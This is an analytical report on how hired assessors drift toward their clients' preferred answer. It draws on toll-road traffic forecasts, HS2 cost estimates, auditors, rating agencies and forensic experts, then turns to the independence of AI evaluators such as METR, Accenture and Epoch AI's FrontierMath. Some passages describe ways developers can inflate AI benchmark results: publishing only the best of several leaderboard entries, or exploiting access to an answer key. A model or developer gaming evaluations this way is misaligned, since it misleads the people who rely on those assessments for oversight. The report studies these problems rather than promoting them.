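In another email in July, Johnston looked back on the job and wrote that the forecasts might rest on 20 key assumptions. He said he had seen each one "pushed to the most favourable position for the revenue", though still within the plausible range, and he called the chance that they would all turn out that way "possible but low". Johnston, who had worked on the forecast, was describing compound optimism. The most important assumptions, on population and employment, came from outside AECOM. Johnston also thought the sponsors had little reason to care about the long term, because they could say that "the experts" had made the forecast and pass the risk to ordinary shareholders,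 whom he called "dumb equity".

The tunnel opened in March 2010. According to Bacon, AECOM had forecast more than 60,000 vehicles a day within a month and 90,000 after six months. After five months actual traffic was 27,000 a day, even though the toll for cars was $2 instead of the planned $4.28. The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012) gives a forecast of about 100,000 vehicles a day after 18 months. The tunnel company became insolvent in February 2011. Bacon adds that even the low case was far above the actual traffic, so if the consortium had printed both, investors would still have seen forecasts that were much too high.

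In May 2012 the tunnel companies' receivers, a bank that had lent to them and a group of share investors all sued AECOM. The firm settled with the receivers and the bank in August 2015. The terms were confidential, but InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road* reported that AECOM paid creditors A$280 million, more than a hundred times its fee, and would stop forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads. AECOM's chief counsel said the settlement had not hurt the Australian company's finances, and the judge thought that company's parent or an insurer might have paid.

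The 696 share investors settled in 2016 for A$121 million, about three months before the trial was due to start. The judge who approved the deal noted that about A$19 million of that went on their legal costs (*Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)*, 2016). Maurice Blackburn, the investors' law firm, said the settlement was on a "no admissions" basis.

Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the forecast was misleading or who was to blame. AECOM denied that it had considered the low case more realistic or the base case unlikely, and said the executive who approved the letter believed in the base case. In case the court disagreed, it also argued that the sponsors had pushed the assumptions upwards and had known that AECOM wanted to include the low case. AECOM was trying to make the sponsors share the bill, so it had a financial reason to argue this. The judge thought Johnston's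 July email "may be open to more than one interpretation". The emails are good evidence that AECOM's planners wanted investors to see both cases and that the consortium's side left one out, but much weaker evidence that anyone thought the base case was false.

The engineering firm Arup faced a similar lawsuit over its traffic forecasts for Airport Link, another Brisbane toll road. Gerard Cavanagh, who had led the forecasting, agreed in court that the firm's models were "utterly absurd", according to Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over "utterly absurd" traffic forecasts*. Arup then settled too. Cavanagh's admission is more direct than anything in the Clem7 emails, but he made it after the road's owner had collapsed, and it does not show what he thought when he made the forecast.

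### Future work and people who object

A forecaster who disagrees with a sponsor still has to consider whether the sponsor will hire them again. In the same July email, Johnston wrote that staying with Leighton would mean "more of the same – so far not all that bad for business!!" A colleague wondered whether Leighton would keep using AECOM now that it was "prepared to flex its muscle".

In 2013, after Clem7 had failed, the New South Wales government chose AECOM as traffic modeller for WestConnex. By late 2015 AECOM also had engineering contracts on the scheme worth more than A$33 million, Bacon reports. The government hired Johnston, by then an independent consultant, to review the traffic model. He had described Australian traffic forecasters as "a very small number of people in a small number of companies". In a market that small, a forecaster has good reason not to offend a sponsor, and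 a sponsor may struggle to find a reviewer with no ties to the forecaster. Bacon's account does not show that these ties changed the WestConnex forecasts.

Some sponsors rewarded the forecaster more directly. Macquarie, an Australian bank, paid AECOM "success fees" in connection with toll roads in the United States. Syncora, which insured Macquarie on those roads, had believed AECOM was an objective adviser and sued when it found out about the fees. Macquarie admitted paying them but said Syncora had never asked how it paid AECOM. In 2013 a New York judge refused to dismiss the case, and the two companies later settled.

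Wachs knew of at least five forecasters whose employers had fired and blacklisted them for objecting to instructions to "revise" a forecast or for telling newspapers about distorted ones. Five cases known to one researcher cannot show how often this happens, but colleagues who see one dismissal may decide not to object. Wachs's cases are anonymous, but a recent British one has a name, a dated memo and an admission by the employer.

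### High Speed 2 and Stephen Cresswell

HS2 Ltd, a government-owned company, runs High Speed 2 (HS2), a publicly funded British railway project. Stephen Cresswell worked for the company on contract as a cost-risk specialist. He complained mainly about Phase 2A, a planned section from the West Midlands to Crewe.

In November 2021 Cresswell sent colleagues several scenarios that tested how the cost forecast would change with different inputs. By his account, one colleague replied that two of the scenarios should be disregarded because they raised the forecast significantly. Cresswell wanted to keep considering them, because the cost of utilities work had recently gone outside its predicted range and the cause might affect other parts of the project.

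In March 2022 he wrote in a memo that Phase 2A would very likely cost more than the money available. He objected especially to the range of possible costs for the planned works. For cuttings and embankments, HS2 Ltd's analysis ranged from a saving of £209 million to an increase of £348 million. He called leaving so wide a range without investigation "not defendable". He also thought savings of 30% on such large components were implausible, and that 5% or 10% would be more realistic.

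Assuming a larger possible saving lowers the average cost estimate. Suppose a component is estimated to cost £100 million, and an analyst treats every figure from £70 million to £130 million as equally likely. The average is £100 million. If the largest credible saving is only 10%, the range starts at £90 million and the average rises to £110 million. In the Clem7 share offer, the sponsors left out the cautious end of the range. HS2 Ltd had a range, but Cresswell complained that its lowest cost figures were too low.

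In April 2022 Cresswell told managers in a memo that the baseline costs had been understated and that he believed this was fraud. He predicted that he would lose his job over the memo. HS2 Ltd ended his contract that September, and he took the company to an employment tribunal. The case ended in July 2024 with a judgment agreed by both sides (Employment Tribunals, *Cresswell v HS2 Limited*, 2024).

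| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cresswell made five "protected disclosures" about cost forecasts | HS2 Ltd admitted this |
| Because of them, HS2 Ltd did not consider him for two consultancy roles and ended his contract | HS2 Ltd admitted this, and the tribunal held it liable by consent |
| HS2 Ltd did not offer him another role in November 2022 because of the disclosures | Cresswell withdrew this claim |
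| Two contractors, Talascend and AtkinsRéalis, were also liable | Cresswell withdrew these claims |
| HS2 Ltd understated its costs, and this was fraud | HS2 Ltd does not accept this, and the judgment contains no finding on it |

A disclosure is protected only if the person making it reasonably believes that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or certain other kinds of wrongdoing. By accepting that Cresswell's disclosures were protected, HS2 Ltd in effect accepted that his belief was reasonable, but not that it was correct. In May 2025, the tribunal in *Stephen Cresswell v HS2 Limited* awarded him £319,070.95 before tax, mainly for lost earnings, plus £10,422 in legal costs.

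HS2 Ltd called it "regrettable" that Cresswell had not been properly protected as a whistleblower, according to City AM's *HS2 regrets failure to protect key whistleblower who raised cost concerns*. It maintained that there had been no criminal activity related to his allegations. In 2023 Cresswell also told the *Sunday Times* that senior officials had ordered him to play down the cost of the line to Leeds, which the government has since cancelled. The disclosures that HS2 Ltd admitted do not mention that order, so it remains an allegation. HS2's new chief executive, Mark Wild, started a full review of its cost and schedule, and the transport department said it was also reviewing the programme's culture.

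### Whether the forecasters believed their numbers

Pressure can also influence people who would never knowingly give a false figure. In *No Lying Game*, a comment in the transport magazine *Access*, its former editor Luci Yamamoto argues that open liars are less common than professionals who are sure that the railway or runway is the right answer. These professionals, she says, "subconsciously" arrive at figures that support the project, and would feel insulted if anyone suspected them of trickery. Lave imagines a planner who finds a passenger forecast too low, lowers the projected incomes by 20% to see what happens, likes the new result and concludes that the income data must have been wrong.

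Checking low forecasts more carefully than high ones can have the same effect. One American transit planner, quoted in Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit*, said that every new run of the model seemed to turn up omissions or errors, but that staff short of time might not look for them unless low ridership was causing a problem. Suppose that a line will attract 100 passengers, and that half of all models wrongly predict 70 and half 130. If planners investigate and correct only the low results, the forecasts they submit will average 115, which is 15% too high even though none of the errors was deliberate.

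Planners who check only disappointing results could, without lying, produce forecasts that mostly err in a project's favour. This also weakens an argument that Wachs makes from his own data. Of the 35 American transit projects he studied, 33 overestimated passenger numbers and 28 underestimated costs, and he concludes, as Flyvbjerg's group did from its own sample, that this cannot happen by accident.

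Some forecasters clearly knew that their forecasts were too favourable. A British planner told Flyvbjerg and Cowi that "you will often as a planner know the real costs", but that it is hard to tell politicians and private backers about them because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Wachs found many forecasters deeply distressed by the double purpose of their work, which would be unlikely if they had all believed their numbers. Flyvbjerg claims that these interviews disprove optimism and honest error as explanations wherever political pressure is high. The interviews do show that some planners in Britain and America deliberately held back what they knew, but they cannot show how many others were sincere.

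Voulgaris (2017) found that American transit forecasts became more accurate and less biased over the long term, as the perceived purpose of forecasting moved from promoting projects to ensuring fair competition for funds, and then to informing local decisions. She attributes some of the improvement in cost estimates to more modest projects. *Scaling the Summit* argues that ridership forecasts became more accurate after they began to matter less to funding. This is equally consistent with deliberate shading and unequal checking, because planners then gain less by distorting a forecast and no longer have reason to look for errors just because the number is low.

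## Why hired assessors drift towards the client's answer

A client can end up with a favourable report because the assessor wants more work, because the client picked the most favourable of several assessors, or because working for the client changed what the assessor believed. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists*, a 2013 post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the courtroom versions of these causes: the "hired gun", the outlier whom one side picks for his fringe views, and the expert who unconsciously slants his testimony to be a good team member. These causes need different remedies. A large fine may deter a hired gun, but it will not stop a client from throwing away honest reports that it dislikes.

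### When shading pays

Suppose an assessor has a probability *h* of keeping the client after an honest report and a higher probability *s* after a shaded one. Keeping the client is worth *V* in future fees. If the assessor shades, there is a probability *d* that someone finds out, and the assessor then loses *L*. An honest report is worth *hV* on average and a shaded one *sV* − *dL*, so shading pays when

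(*s* − *h*) × *V* > *d* × *L*

If future fees are worth $1 million and shading the assessment raises the chance of keeping the client from 60% to 90%, the assessor gains $300,000 on average. If discovery would cost $5 million, shading pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 6%. Small distortions are harder to detect than large ones, so an assessor who would never invent a number may still gain by choosing, for each assumption, the plausible value that most favours the client. Denis Johnston described this pattern in the case of Clem7. An unpaid assessor, as METR was for Claude Mythos 5.2, can face the same calculation if it values access to the next model.

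The part of *V* that matters is the money the assessor would lose if the client left, which is less than the whole fee because the staff could do other work. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo analysed this loss in two papers in 1981, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains her reasoning. An auditor has to learn how a new client's business works, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Competition forces auditors to bid below cost for the first year and recover the loss afterwards. Suppose the first audit costs $150,000 and each later one $100,000, and the auditor charges $110,000 every year. It loses $40,000 in the first year and needs four more years to earn that back. If the client threatens to leave after the first year, the auditor stands to lose the $40,000 it expected to recover.

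The auditor's other clients give it a reason not to shade a report, because they may leave if they find out. Simunic and Stein describe the fees from these clients as a "collateral bond". If shading raises the chance of keeping a $40,000 client by 30 percentage points, the auditor gains $12,000 on average. Assuming all its other clients would leave on discovery, the chance of discovery would have to be 30% to deter an auditor with one other client of the same value, but only 0.3% to deter one with a hundred. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, therefore expected larger firms to be more independent.

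Simunic and Stein pointed out that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year. They also thought the link between a firm's size and its ability to find problems was very vague. A large firm may have more reason to report the problems it finds, but that does not make it better at finding them.

Firm size may also be the wrong measure if a local partner makes the decision. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the local offices of America's five largest accounting firms. Measured by clients' sales, no client made up even 0.2% of its auditor's national business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's business. Losing a big client could mean job cuts at that office and lower pay for the partner, even if it barely affected the firm as a whole.

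The chance of punishment is hard to measure, but some figures exist for American auditors. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts, or 17%. Some auditors in the 533 cases had probably done nothing wrong, so 17% probably understates the risk to a guilty one. But the figure covers only cases that came to light. If half of all misrepresentations stay hidden, the chance of a charge across all of them is under 9%. The SEC was also significantly less likely to charge the largest firms, perhaps because their audits were better.

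### Choosing among honest assessors

A client can get a biased result even if no assessor slants their findings. Suppose a transport authority asks several consultants to forecast passenger numbers and publishes only the highest forecast. Even if each consultant is honest and as likely to be too high as too low, the highest forecast will usually be too high, because the authority tends to pick whichever consultant made the largest error in its favour.

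If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the size of this bias depends only on their spread and the number of forecasts. With the truth set at zero and errors measured in standard deviations, the highest of *n* forecasts equals *x* when one forecast equals *x* and the other *n* − 1 are lower. The probability density of the highest forecast is therefore *n* × φ(*x*) × Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1), where φ is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ is the share of errors below *x*. The highest of three forecasts is on average 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations above the truth. The last column below gives an example in which the true number of daily passengers is 100,000 and the standard deviation is 20,000.

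| Honest forecasts obtained | Average error of the highest (standard deviations) | Chance that it is too high | Average published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% | 111,000 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 88% | 117,000 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 97% | 123,000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% | 131,000 |

Most of the bias comes from the second and third forecasts. The bias is smaller if the consultants share data and methods, because a client cannot gain by choosing among forecasts that contain the same error. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the figures in the second column are multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them. Assessor shopping therefore works best where methods are unsettled and honest experts disagree widely. An AI developer benefits in the same way when it enters several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and reveals only the best score.

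Readers could correct for the bias if they knew how many reports the client had obtained, but a client has no reason to tell them. It may not need to pay for the reports it rejects. In 2008 Brian Clarkson, then president of the credit-rating agency Moody's, acknowledged "a lot of rating shopping". He said the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

A client can also choose an assessor for their known opinions, and assessors can add to this selection by turning down some clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists who worked where courts could impose the death penalty whether they would evaluate a defendant for the prosecution, the defence or the court. 140 would work for any of them and 42 for none. Another 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence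 and the court, but not for the prosecution. Nobody would work for the prosecution and refuse the defence.

The 18 experts who would turn down only the prosecution opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side. Their support averaged 2.0, against 3.3, on a scale where 9 is the strongest support. A defence lawyer may therefore hire an expert whose sincere views already favour the defence. However, most of the sample said they would work for either side, and experts' survey answers may not match the cases they accept.

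### Shading and shopping in credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a bond issuer is to repay its debt, and the issuer usually pays them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; later published in the *Journal of Finance*) presents a mathematical model in which an agency can inflate its rating and an issuer can shop for a better one.

In the model, half of investments are good and never default. The others are bad and default with probability *p*. The agency gets a private signal that correctly identifies an investment's type with probability *e*. It sets a fee and proposes a rating, but the issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. No issuer pays for a bad rating. An agency whose signal indicates a bad investment can therefore report that and earn nothing, or call the investment good and collect the fee.

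Investors catch the agency if it rates a bad investment as good and the investment defaults. After a bad signal, the investment is bad with probability *e* and then defaults with probability *p*, so the chance of getting caught is *e* × *p*. The agency inflates the rating if the fee is larger than *e* × *p* × *R*, where *R* is the future profit it would lose if caught. This is the shading condition in the extreme case where inflating the rating raises the chance of payment from zero to one. If the signal is right 80% of the time, 25% of bad investments default and the agency would lose $10 million of future profit, it inflates the rating for any fee above $2 million.

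In the model, sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, but trusting investors take its rating at face value. A good rating is worth more to the issuer when more investors are trusting, so the agency can charge more for it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. They cite one study that found ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the American housing boom, and another that found agencies rated large issuers' products more favourably.

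Competition between agencies may make the problem worse even if they are honest. If each agency's signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from one agency. If the issuer can go to two independent agencies, the chance of at least one good rating rises to 36%. The issuer publishes that one, and trusting investors do not wonder why the other is missing. For a wide range of values in the model, a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one, although investors would learn more from two published ratings.

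Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". A real agency can blame bad luck, which weakens the deterrent. They also examined an agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three main agencies, which required issuers to pay for a rating upfront, whatever the result. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate the rating, but the issuer can still hide a rating it dislikes.

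### How working for one side affects judgement

Even an assessor who expects nothing from the client may start to see the case the client's way. Court records suggest this but do not prove it. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* looks at trials over whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences. It reports that opposing experts' scores for the same offender had an agreement of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect, and tended to favour the side that had hired the expert. But lawyers look for experts who will support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, so selection alone could account for the gap.

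In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ran an experiment in which lawyers did not choose the experts. They offered psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tests that predict whether an offender is dangerous, on condition that they return three weeks later for paid work scoring case files. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 returned. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. The experts then scored the same three files, taken from real cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four of the 108 guessed that it was a study.

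One of the tests, the PCL-R, measures psychopathy and relies a lot on the scorer's judgement. On each of the three main files, the "prosecution" experts scored the offender about three points higher on average than the "defence" experts. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. A score of 30 or more usually counts as dangerous, so six points could matter to a court. The other test, the Static-99, is more standardised, and the gap was smaller.

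The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. Publishing the best of three honest estimates happens to produce a bias of the same size, but these experts had not competed for the job.

A conversation with a lawyer was enough to cause the gap, and neither experience nor attitudes to sex offenders explained it. But the experiment had no group working for a neutral client, so it cannot show whether one side's scores shifted or both sides' did. It also cannot show that the bias was unconscious. Some of the experts may have hoped for more work, and a few may have been acting as hired guns, according to the Volokh Conspiracy post. The experts denied being biased even after they saw their scores. "Basically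 everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told Pacific Standard. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each of them that they had been hired by either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. The three groups gave similar ratings of the child's credibility, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the alleged victim's lawyers did. Half the participants used a structured method for comparing rival explanations, which made no significant difference. The researchers wanted at least 206 participants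 but could not find enough with the right knowledge, so they may have missed a smaller effect on the ratings.

Experts who agree on a score can also present it differently. In Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, evaluators who worked for the defence said they would prefer to report five-year reoffending rates, which are lower, and to include statements of uncertainty, while prosecution evaluators preferred ten-year rates. A Swedish transport agency can similarly choose whether to present a 4% or a 66% overrun.

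### Experiments with auditors and negotiators

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed that auditors undergo "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, published experiments on how such conflicts affect judgement.

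In the first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms read five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. The difference was statistically significant but modest, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the auditors had reason to be strict, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a scandal, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

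The second experiment separated belief from incentive more clearly. Moore and colleagues put 112 people, mostly young adults, into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients and then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. Agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. Nobody else would see the estimate, so an agent had nothing to gain by skewing it. The sellers' agents still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

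Some agents had a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others could win future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates, but with only 56 agents divided among six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The agents knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. By their own account, it had opened a gap of about $1 million between the two sides, when the real gap was $7.8 million.

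In a third experiment, every agent got a fixed $9, and some never met their client. The private estimates still differed by about $5 million. Moore and colleagues concede that, unlike auditors, people playing a role for a few dollars do not face prosecution for fraud. The agents may also have wanted their private figure to match what they had already told the client. That would be a different mechanism, but an assessor who has defended a draft in front of a client may feel the same pressure to be consistent.

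### Telling the causes apart

A biased report looks the same whatever caused the bias. To tell the causes apart, an investigator has to change one part of the relationship between client and assessor while holding the rest constant, or see reports that the client did not publish.

| Cause | Useful test | Result if the cause is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Vary future fees or the chance of a check, with the same client and evidence | Bias shrinks as fees fall or checks increase |
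| Selection | Compare published reports with every report the client obtained | Published reports lean towards the client, but the full set does not |
| Allegiance | Assign assessors to clients at random and pay them for accurate private estimates | Private estimates still lean towards the client |

Clients rarely permit such tests, though researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat did randomly assign environmental auditors to factories. The causes can also add up. If allegiance shifts every forecast by 0.4 standard deviations and the client publishes the most favourable of three, the average error is about 1.25 standard deviations. Neal makes a similar point about experts, who may lean towards one side before the lawyer hires them and lean further once they hear the lawyer's theory of the case.

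### When reputation keeps assessors honest

Assessors commonly reply that shading their findings would be foolish, because their reputation is all they have to sell. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2002), Gunther and Moore, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, wrote that market forces had a successful record of disciplining ineffective auditors. In the model Cole and Cooley present in *Rating Agencies*, reputation makes ratings reliable, but some distortion remains because buyers need not disclose the ratings they buy.

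Reynolds and Francis provide some of the best evidence for this reply. Among 2,439 American companies that had losses or were short of cash in 1996, large clients of a local audit office were more likely than small ones to receive a warning that they might fail. Such warnings often lead a client to change auditors, so an office worried about fees should have avoided giving them to large clients. The researchers think offices were stricter with large clients because a failed audit of a prominent company would do more damage to the auditor's reputation and bring larger lawsuits. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms, sent the paper to the SEC when it was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. A more important limitation is that the study compares large clients with small ones and assumes that auditors treat the small ones objectively. If auditors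 were slightly lenient towards every company that hired them, as in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the comparison would not show it.

Reputation deters an assessor less if most of its income comes from the work it is tempted to bias. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, showed in a model that a rating agency stays honest only if enough of its income comes from simpler products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough, because investors then believe it. They also found that the share of American subprime mortgage securities with the top rating rose over the eight years before their study, other things being equal. The rise fits the model, but it could also have come from an honest mistake about house prices that all the agencies made. Bar-Isaac and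 Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a good reputation changes over time with fees, default rates and expectations about the future.

Somebody also has to be able to discover the error. Investors can check a toll road's traffic forecast by counting cars within months of the opening, but a report on a rare catastrophe is much harder to check. If an assessor puts the risk from an AI model at 0.1% when it is really 1%, there is still a 99% chance that no catastrophe happens and the report looks sound.

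A discovered error must then have consequences for the people who made it. AECOM reportedly settled with creditors over Clem7 for just over 100 times its fee, so even a 1% chance of such a loss would have outweighed the fee. But a parent company or an insurer may have paid, and new clients still hired both AECOM and the firm behind Miami's metro forecast. An assessor with a poor reputation among readers can still have a good one among the clients who do the hiring.

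Clients sometimes want a strict assessor. Erinc, in a study with Angela Pettinicchio, found that companies preferred auditors that did better in inspections by the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. A company that needs investors to trust its accounts has a reason to buy a credible audit, and it could use the inspection results to identify good auditors. A sponsor that needs only one approval for one tunnel has less use for such an auditor.

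Even a strong concern for reputation does little about allegiance, because assessors cannot fully correct a bias that they underestimate. Nor does it stop assessor shopping, which can damage the reputations of honest assessors. If three honest forecasters compete for every project and the client always publishes the highest forecast, each forecaster's public record will be 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. An outsider who sees only the published forecasts cannot tell these forecasters from one who shades every report.

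## Choosing, paying and equipping AI evaluators

An AI developer can influence an assessment long before the assessor has any findings. The developer usually picks the assessor and decides how to pay, and it has a large say over which version of the model the assessor tests, for how long and with what tools. Contracts, donor lists and job histories often reveal these opportunities for influence. Proof that a developer used one to change a result is much rarer, because it requires a comparison, such as two runs of the same test under different conditions.

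### Accenture as business partner and evaluator

In December 2025, Anthropic announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Accenture (Anthropic, 2025). The companies were forming a joint business group around Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on it. By September 2026, Accenture had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc.

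That month Anthropic also made Accenture its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because, it says, the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist yet.

On the day of the announcement, 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. Under the letter's conditions, an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with AI companies and should accept no reward that depends on its findings. Accenture would presumably fail the first condition. It could meet the second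 by taking a flat fee, but it would still have an interest in protecting its partnership.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The paper says Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep the client. Accenture's position differs in that it also sells services built on Claude, so a damaging report could reduce its sales even if Anthropic never complained.

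But Accenture also has a reason to look for faults, since its customers may blame it if Claude fails them. Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. Accenture is also large enough to survive the loss of one client, though Faculty's managers, like the local audit offices that Reynolds and Francis studied, may feel such a loss more than the parent company would. The agreement was announced before any findings, so for now it shows only an opportunity for influence.

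### METR's donors, free tokens and social ties

METR refuses the kind of fee that Accenture will receive. Its funding comes mainly from foundations, pooled funds and individual donors, and it declines donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR's *Updates* report commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

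METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are fragments of text, and the companies charge for the use of their models by the token. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product the companies sell, and estimates that METR's supply would fetch many millions of dollars if METR resold it, which Gyges is sure it would never do. An assessor can hardly test a model without using it, so some free use is reasonable. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, so a company that cut off the supply would hurt that work as well as an evaluation.

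Other assessors make the same distinction. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) recounts an exchange in which Miles Brundage explained that AVERI, the auditing institute he runs, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for model use from six companies, including DeepMind. Having six suppliers makes AVERI less dependent on any one of them, but an assessor that wants to test a particular company's model still needs access from that company.

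Gyges also traces the money behind METR's donors. Investors in Anthropic are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker whose former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits there is no proof. Even if this is true, the donors might want either a lenient report, because they invest in Anthropic, or an alarming one, because they fund AI safety work.

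The social ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them. Some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. The forensic experts whose scores shifted after 15 minutes with a lawyer give some support to the concern, since friends spend far more time together.

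*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's policy for such cases. METR writes down the full details of any potential conflict and how the staff concerned contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman believes the public would. He asks how people would feel about an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" if its money came from a charity with ties to oil companies. The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself, and its idea of a reasonable person may be more forgiving than its critics'.

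*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports, based on METR's own disclosures, that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR could still truthfully answer "No" to a question in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, because the question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It leaves out job offers, recent employment and past consulting. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

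None of these ties proves that METR softened a finding, and some of its published work must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. In March 2026 a METR employee reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in November METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. These findings count against Gyges's claim, made in September, that METR was never meaningfully independent. They do not rule out a milder bias, because an assessor can publish awkward findings and still give a friend the benefit of the doubt on close calls. Someone without such ties would have to judge the same evidence to detect that bias.

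Gyges's point about numbers holds whatever METR's motives are. METR has told journalists it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. With so few people, METR has to leave most of Anthropic's work unexamined.

### When the client owns the test

Epoch AI published its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and said that it had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, later explained on LessWrong that the agreement had barred the group from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians about it. Some knew that an AI company was providing money,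 but not which one.

In January 2025 Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI was preparing another 50, for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the answers. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

The contract therefore gave the client control over when readers learned who had paid, and they first saw the benchmark without that information. The client's access to the answers could also have affected o3's score, though no evidence shows that OpenAI trained on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine, but said the group could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. A developer can gain from an answer key without training on it, for example by trying several ways of prompting the model and keeping the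 one that solves the most problems.

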